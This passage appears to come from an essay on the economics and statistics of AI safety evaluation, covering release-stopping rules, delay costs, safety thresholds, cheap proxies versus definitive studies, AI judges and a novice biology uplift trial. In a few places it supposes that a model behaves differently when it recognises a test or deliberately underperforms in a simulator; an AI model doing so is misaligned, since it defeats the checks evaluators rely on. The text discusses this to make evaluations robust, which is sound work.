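When profits are more volatile, the boundaries move closer together, because the firm learns less from each month of the pilot. The average time to a decision can rise or fall, since the firm needs less evidence but gathers it more slowly. A developer whose pilot produces very noisy data on misuse may therefore do better to decide early than to extend the pilot.

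Economic models of AI adoption reach different conclusions partly because they assume different things about learning. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes that society learns about the risks as time passes, and finds that adoption should be gradual. If the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth makes the best adoption path slower, because there is more to lose. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2025) considers learning from use. This generally favours faster adoption, because people discover harms sooner, and the case is stronger if adoption is reversible.

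The two arguments apply to different risks. A laboratory test can measure whether a model helps with a known type of cyberattack, so society can learn about that risk before release. But society may learn how fraudsters will combine a model with other tools only once the model is in use. If that harm is also reversible, a small release can be better than a long wait. If a risk is irreversible and hard to study before release, neither waiting nor a pilot provides much reassurance, and the developer may have to withhold the system or find a safer way to study it.

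### Who pays for the delay

The best stopping point for a developer may not be the best for society. In the harmful-or-safe example, if each run costs society $100,000 in delay, the best stopping rule for society would use about seven runs on average. But if the developer would bear only $2 million of the $20 million harm and would still forgo $5 million by withholding a safe system, it would release the system without testing. Even knowing for certain whether the system was harmful would be worth only $400,000 to the developer, and the noisy runs would cost it more than their results were worth.

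A developer can also test for longer than society would want. Users may gain much more from a system that finds security flaws than they pay for it. If each run's delay costs society $500,000 but the developer only $100,000, the developer will do about seven runs when society would prefer about two. Fear of lawsuits or a damaged reputation may also lead a developer to test for too long.

Competition tends to raise the private cost of delay. Suppose a developer loses $500,000 during each run, $400,000 of which is profit that moves to a rival with an equally good product. Society loses only the other $100,000. The developer will still do about two runs instead of seven, because it loses the whole $500,000. If its rivals had to wait too, its private cost would fall towards society's.

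How much harm a developer prevents by withholding a system also depends on what its rivals do. If a rival is about to release an equally harmful system, withholding may prevent little harm. But if the rival would withhold its own system after seeing a bad test result, publishing that result may prevent more harm than the developer's decision to withhold.

One response is to have the developer do the testing and a regulator decide on release. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, analyse this arrangement, mainly for drug approval. Their benchmark is Wald's solution for a single decision maker who counts the payoffs of both parties. Compared with this benchmark, a regulator that pays none of the testing costs may ask for too much evidence, while a developer that bears little of the harm may offer too little. Henry and Ottaviani find that if information is costly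 enough, society does best by letting the party that does the research make the approval decision.

This result is a weak argument for letting AI developers approve their own systems. The result depends on the cost of information, and a developer's estimate of that cost includes profits that would go to a rival rather than be lost altogether. A regulator would need an independent estimate of the cost before relying on the result.

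An outsider can learn little from a release decision about how a company weighs these costs. Suppose a company shelves a planned release after bad results in its internal safety tests. That decision is consistent with a policy of withholding a system when the evidence is bad enough, but also with a policy of postponing release while the company makes changes and tests again. An outsider would need to know the company's boundaries before the tests to tell whether it had followed either policy. Shelving a release also keeps open the option of a later one, so it commits the company to less than abandoning the model would.

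### Fixed safety thresholds

Critics of this approach may argue that developers should have to meet a fixed threshold, such as a chance of serious harm below 1%, instead of trading safety against delay. Developers can estimate their lost revenue much more precisely than rare harms, for which estimates vary by orders of magnitude, so a cost calculation can be biased towards release. A developer can also adjust its estimates after a bad result. Outsiders can check whether a developer has met a threshold more easily than they can check its estimate of the cost of delay.

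But a fixed threshold involves the same trade-off, with the costs left unstated. In the harmful-or-safe example, the best policy when delay costs $100,000 per run is to release at a 1.9% probability of harm and withhold at 88%. If delay cost $500,000 per run, the 1.9% threshold would be too strict, because the policy's total expected loss would be $4.1 million, slightly worse than deciding at once without any tests. If the possible harm were $2 billion instead of $20 million, the threshold would be too lax, since releasing at 1.9% would accept about $39 million in expected harm for a benefit of $5 million.

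A threshold may also be impossible to reach. Suppose that if a system is harmful, there is a 10% chance the test can't detect the harm, perhaps because the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Then 2% of such systems are harmful and undetectable, and 80% are safe. However many favourable results the developer collects, the chance of harm can't fall below 2/82, or about 2.4%. A developer who has to get below 1% should therefore improve the test or withhold the system.

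One compromise is to set the threshold in terms of expected loss instead of probability, so that a larger potential harm requires stronger evidence. *New Developments in Ranking and Selection* (Branke, Chick and Schmidt, 2005) compared stopping rules in simulations of picking the best of several systems. A rule that stopped when the expected loss from a wrong choice fell below a target was the most robust and the easiest to set correctly, and it was usually the most efficient. Rules based on the probability of a good choice were sometimes more efficient but were harder to control. The simulations had no catastrophic losses, so they support using this kind of rule but not any particular target for AI.

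A strict limit is easiest to justify for permanent catastrophes, because people may reject the assumption that enough ordinary benefits can compensate for them. A regulator could set an absolute limit for those harms and use expected losses for the rest. It could also require the developer to publish its boundaries, the loss it assigns to delay and the default decision before testing starts. If the default is to withhold, a developer that runs out of time before reaching the release boundary can't treat the missing evidence as permission to release.

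## Dividing effort between cheap proxies and definitive studies

An evaluator can often measure the same risk in several ways. To find out whether a model would help novices make a virus, an institute can give the model written questions about virology or watch novices work in a laboratory for two months. The written test is a proxy, a cheap evaluation whose result correlates with the quantity of interest. The laboratory trial is a definitive study, which measures that quantity directly, or nearly so. Few budgets cover more than an occasional definitive study, so the institute has to decide how much to spend on each kind of evidence and how to combine the results.

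### Correcting a cheap average

Suppose an institute wants to know how far a model's cyberattack plans would get on average, on a scale from 0 to 100. Security professionals can test a plan on a realistic copy of a company's network for $1,000. A simple simulator can score the same plan for $1. With $100,000, the institute could have the professionals score 100 plans. Instead, it has them score 94 and runs the simulator on 6,000, including those 94.

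The professionals' scores average 30 on the 94 shared plans. The simulator's scores average 40 on those plans and 46 on all 6,000, so the shared plans were probably weaker than usual, and the institute should adjust the professionals' average upward. If the two kinds of score have a correlation of 0.9 and the same spread, the corrected estimate is 30 + 0.9 × (46 − 40), or 35.4. The simulator scores plans about ten points too high, but this doesn't affect the estimate because the correction uses only the difference between two simulator averages.

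Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger (2016), in *Optimal Model Management for Multifidelity Monte Carlo Estimation*, work out how to divide the budget. Let n be the number of expensive runs, N the number of cheap runs, r the correlation between them, and σ the standard deviation of the expensive scores. With the best weight on the correction, which is r times the ratio of the two standard deviations, the variance of the estimate is

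σ² [(1 − r²)/n + r²/N].

The cheap score can't predict a share 1 − r² of the variation in the expensive scores, so only the n expensive runs average that share out. All N cheap runs help to average out the rest. If an expensive run costs C and a cheap run costs c, the last dollar spent on each has the same benefit when (1 − r²)/(n²C) = r²/(N²c). The best ratio is therefore

N/n = √(r²C/((1 − r²)c)).

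Compared with spending the whole budget on expensive runs, this plan multiplies the variance by (√(1 − r²) + r√(c/C))². The table gives the results when an expensive run costs 1,000 times as much as a cheap one.

| Correlation | Cheap runs per expensive run | Reduction in variance | Reduction if cheap runs were free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 7% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 18 | 22% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 31 | 46% | 49% |
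| 0.9 | 65 | 78% | 81% |
| 0.99 | 222 | 97% | 98% |

At a correlation of 0.9, the institute gives up six expensive runs and gets the precision of about 460 expensive runs. At 0.5, it gets the precision of about 130. Once the proxy is this cheap, making it cheaper hardly helps, so the institute should try to improve the correlation instead.

The closer the proxy's cost is to that of the expensive run, the more strongly their results must correlate for the proxy to reduce the variance. The correlation must be above 0.57 if the proxy costs a tenth as much, and above 0.8 if it costs a quarter as much.

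The method also works with several proxies. Suppose a proxy costs a tenth as much as the definitive measurement and has a correlation of 0.9 with it. Using this proxy reduces the variance by 48%. Adding a second proxy with a correlation of only 0.5, at a thousandth of the cost of the definitive measurement, increases the reduction to 53%. Peherstorfer and colleagues find that the benefit of an extra proxy depends on what it adds to the others, so a varied set can be better than a set of the most accurate ones.

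In their engineering examples, the method reduced computing time by up to four orders of magnitude. One example was a simulation of how far a damaged plate bends. The fastest proxy had a correlation of 0.998 with the full simulation and took about 1/270,000 of the computing time. Both calculations modelled the same plate with the same physics. AI evaluators are unlikely to find a proxy that good for human behaviour.

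### AI judges checked by people

Many evaluators have one language model grade another's answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. Prediction-powered inference corrects the average of such grades. In its simplest form, people grade a random subset of the answers, and the evaluator calculates how much higher or lower the human grades are than the AI grades on average, then adds that difference to the AI judge's average over all the answers. This is the same correction as before, with a weight of one on the AI grades. If human and AI grades have the same spread, a weight of one reduces the variance only when their correlation is above 0.5, so later versions of the method estimate the best weight from the data.

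Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, calculate how often to ask for the expensive grade. Let M be the mean squared difference between the two grades, and V the variance of the expensive grades. The best fixed rate is

p = √(cM/(C(V − M))).

Suppose that half of all answers pass, so V is 0.25, and that a human grade costs 1,000 times as much as an AI grade. If the AI judge disagrees with people on 13% of answers, people should grade about 3.3% of all answers. This gives the same precision as human grading alone at 45% lower cost.

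The evaluator can do better by having people grade more of the answers that the judge is likely to get wrong. The best grading rate for each answer is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on it, up to a cutoff above which people grade every answer. If half the answers are easy and half are hard, and the judge is wrong on 1% of the easy ones and 25% of the hard ones, people should grade hard answers five times as often as easy ones. This raises the saving from 45% to 61%. To keep the estimate right on average, the evaluator divides each correction by the probability that a person would grade that answer.

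Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on 1,073 comparisons between GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Their method needed about 40% of the usual budget to estimate GPT-4's win rate to within about five percentage points. The expensive grade was a majority vote of ten answers from Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap one came from a smaller model trained to predict those votes, so the result shows how well one AI judge can stand in for another, not for people. In a test with human labels, the method also beat human grading alone, but choosing which answers to send to people added little. The savings were also smaller when the evaluator had no earlier data and had to collect 200 expensive grades before starting.

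Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) are less optimistic. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, they show that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, correcting the judge's errors can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. In the table's terms, this is a correlation of at most about 0.7. The savings in their experiments were even smaller. The limit matters most for the newest models, which may be better than any available judge.

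Another approach, from *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), builds the judge's true and false positive rates into the estimate and allows these rates to differ between kinds of output. The paper points out that most evaluators either treat the judge's grades as true or apply rough fixes, such as averaging over several prompts.

These rates matter a lot when failures are rare. Suppose a judge detects 90% of harmful answers, wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and flags 6% of all answers. The true rate of harmful answers is then (6% − 5%)/(90% − 5%), or about 1.2%. If the judge wrongly flags 6% of harmless answers instead of 5%, the estimate falls to zero. An evaluator therefore has to measure the false positive rate very precisely, which takes many human labels.

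Ling and colleagues add that these methods often reduce the cost of human grading but not the cost of running the model under test. If each answer requires an expensive agent run, cheaper grading may barely reduce the total cost.

### Choosing what to test and how to test it

The methods described so far estimate a single average. An evaluator with several options also has to choose which option to test next, and whether to use the proxy or the definitive measurement. *Multi-Information Source Optimization* (Poloczek, Wang and Frazier, 2016) extends the knowledge gradient to make both choices at once.

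In their model, a run of method ℓ on option x returns the option's true value plus a bias δ(ℓ, x) and random noise. Repeating the run averages out the noise but not the bias. The evaluator starts with a prior for the true values and another for each method's biases, usually with a mean of zero. The biases of similar options can be correlated, so if the evaluator finds that a simulator overrates one malware filter, they also expect it to overrate similar ones. Methods that share an approach or staff can have correlated biases too.

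The score of each pair of method and option is the expected improvement in the final choice, divided by the cost of the run:

score(ℓ, x) = (expected best estimate after the run − best estimate now)/cost of the run.

This formula uses estimates of the true values, so a proxy run scores high only if it is likely to change which option appears to have the best true value. The single-source algorithm for correlated options computes the numerator.

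Poloczek and colleagues tested the method on setting a company's stock levels for eight components, using three simulations with costs of 0.5, 3.9 and 17.1 per run. Results from the cheapest and most expensive simulations differed on average by about 5% of the best achievable profit. The method mostly used the cheapest simulation to find a promising region. It usually first used the middle one after 60 to 80 runs, and it used the most expensive one at most once, near the end. It matched a competing method's result at 6.3% of the cost.

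The 6.3% leaves out the initial data that both methods used to learn how the simulations were related. This data consisted of 2.5 starting points for each component, or 20 runs of each simulation, at a total cost of 430. The search then added about 55. Including the initial data raises the figure to about 37%. An AI evaluator can't leave out this data, because learning how a proxy relates to a definitive study requires running definitive studies.

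In the running example, suppose the institute can do the usual 16-run study of the malware filter for $152,000, or run a benchmark for $5,000. The benchmark has almost no noise, but its estimate of the filter's net benefit has an unknown bias with a standard deviation of $20 million. This makes the benchmark as informative as four direct runs and worth $19,700, or $3.90 per dollar. The study is worth $251,000, or $1.65 per dollar, so the institute should start with the benchmark.

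After the benchmark, the study is worth paying for only if the estimate has risen above about minus $9.3 million, which happens 44% of the time. Running the benchmark first and the study only in those cases has a net value of $211,000, compared with $99,000 for starting with the study and $153,000 for always doing both. Most of the benefit comes from skipping the study when the benchmark result is poor.

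The score can also rank a useful proxy too low, because it is calculated only one step ahead. If the benchmark's bias had a standard deviation of $40 million, the benchmark would be as informative as a single direct run and worth only $10 by itself, so the institute would go straight to the study. But running the benchmark first, and the study only if the estimate stays above about minus $10.9 million, would raise the net value from $99,000 to about $132,000.

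### A laboratory trial with novices

Biology has one of the clearest contrasts between a proxy and a definitive study. Language models outperform experts on written benchmarks such as the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, which cover biological knowledge, laboratory protocols, troubleshooting and short tasks on a computer. These benchmarks don't measure whether a beginner can keep cells alive, notice that a model's advice is wrong, or carry out a procedure that takes several days.

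Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety classifiers turned off. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, both groups attempted tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. They received no protocols and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

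The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the group with language models, 5.2% (4 of 77) completed all three, compared with 6.6% (5 of 76) in the group without them. The difference was not statistically significant. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group (p = 0.059).

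The trial had little statistical power, so it doesn't show that the models were useless. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but the actual rates were much lower. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by three quarters. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% power would take about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as took part.

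Hong and colleagues also pooled the results across tasks after the trial, and estimated that access to models multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They tracked how far participants got through 22 steps, and more people in the group with models completed each step except the last step of DNA assembly. Counting steps gives more information per participant than counting completions, but it is itself a proxy. Models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and reagents, so a quick start on DNA assembly did not lead to more successes.

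The trial required about 22,600 hours of participants' time. At an assumed $20 an hour, participants' pay alone would be about $450,000, or $3,000 per person, before staff, equipment and materials. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an attempt at a benchmark task costs a little under $2 on average, so a cost ratio of 1,000 is realistic for this kind of risk.

The correction formula still can't convert benchmark scores into laboratory results, because it requires both measurements on the same units. For assessing how dangerous each new model is, those units are models. One trial in which participants switched freely between many models gives roughly one paired observation, which isn't enough to estimate a correlation.

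An institute could apply the formula to people instead. It could have thousands of novices plan an experiment online, with or without a language model, and bring a random 150 of them into a laboratory. This would make the trial more precise if the quality of a person's plan predicted their success in the laboratory. The result would still apply only to the models the novices used.

That is a serious limitation because models change faster than researchers can run trials. OpenAI released GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended, so participants used older models for most of it. The researchers published their results six months after the last session. They warn that the results may not be a good estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier models, because newer tools make fewer errors in sequence analysis and users are becoming more skilled. An institute can run a benchmark on a new model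 soon after release, but it can't use the 2025 trial to determine how a higher score translates into laboratory success.

### When the relation breaks down

The main objection to proxies is that their correlation with definitive results, estimated from a few studies, may not hold for the next model. Even if the correlation stays the same, a few studies estimate it imprecisely. If the correlation across ten paired studies is 0.9, the 95% interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.98, so free proxy runs would reduce the variance by anywhere from 39% to 95%.

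Developers can also break the relation by optimising for the proxy. In the cyberattack example, suppose a developer trains its next model on the simulator, so that its plans score 20 points higher there but work no better on a real network. An institute that predicts the professionals' average from last year's data will raise its prediction from 30 to 48. Underestimating the average is more dangerous, and could happen if the new model has learned to do badly in the simulator, or recognises it as a test and holds back. If its simulator scores fell by 20 points, the institute would predict an average of 12 when the true average is still 30.

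The best protection is to do some definitive runs on the new model. If professionals score a random sample of the new model's plans, a uniform 20-point change in the simulator's scores shifts both simulator averages equally and cancels out. A small sample can also show that the old relation has failed. If the professionals' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, ten plans can estimate the average gap between their scores and the predictions to within about three points. A gap of 18 points would be obvious, and the check would cost $10,000.

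New definitive runs keep the estimate right on average, but they don't guarantee the expected precision. Suppose the institute sets the weight and the division of runs for a correlation of 0.9. If the true correlation is 0.5, the variance is 3% lower than with definitive runs alone, instead of the expected 78%. If it is 0.3, the variance is 35% higher. The institute should therefore recalculate the correlation and the weight from the new shared runs.

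These runs should include cases the proxy rates as safe. Ling and colleagues recommend random coverage and paired human checks because a weak proxy can miss important items. If professionals try only the plans the simulator rates as dangerous, they will never find the dangerous plans it misses. Keeping some test questions secret also makes it harder for developers to train on them. An institute can also use several proxies if they don't all depend on the same assumptions.

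A laboratory trial is too slow and expensive to repeat for every release, so the institute should assume a larger possible bias in its benchmarks with each new model, just as it allows for drift between studies. As the possible bias grows, the benchmarks become less informative and a new trial becomes more valuable. The institute should also decide in advance what benchmark result would lead it to commission a trial, so that a developer can't argue afterwards that the result was a fluke.

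### When a cheap proxy is worth nothing

A proxy with no correlation to the quantity of interest is worthless even if it is free. A proxy with some correlation can also be worthless if the evaluator uses it badly. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that an AI judge's raw grades are useless in their method if

M ≥ V × C/(C + c).

For a judge that costs almost nothing, this means its mean squared error is at least as large as the variance of the human grades. In that case, the evaluator should pay for human grades on the whole sample.

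When failures are rare, even an accurate judge can meet this condition. If 10% of answers are harmful, the variance of the human grades is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. A judge that disagrees with people on 9% of answers is therefore useless, even though it is right 91% of the time. A judge that called every answer harmless would be right 90% of the time. If only 1% of answers are harmful, a judge has to be right more than 99% of the time to be useful.

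The evaluator can make some of these judges useful by giving their grades a smaller weight. Suppose a judge misgrades 10% of harmful answers and 10% of harmless ones. When 10% of answers are harmful, its grades are useless at full weight, but the best weight can reduce the variance by up to 39%. When 1% of answers are harmful, the reduction is at most 7%, because about 11 of every 12 answers the judge flags are harmless.
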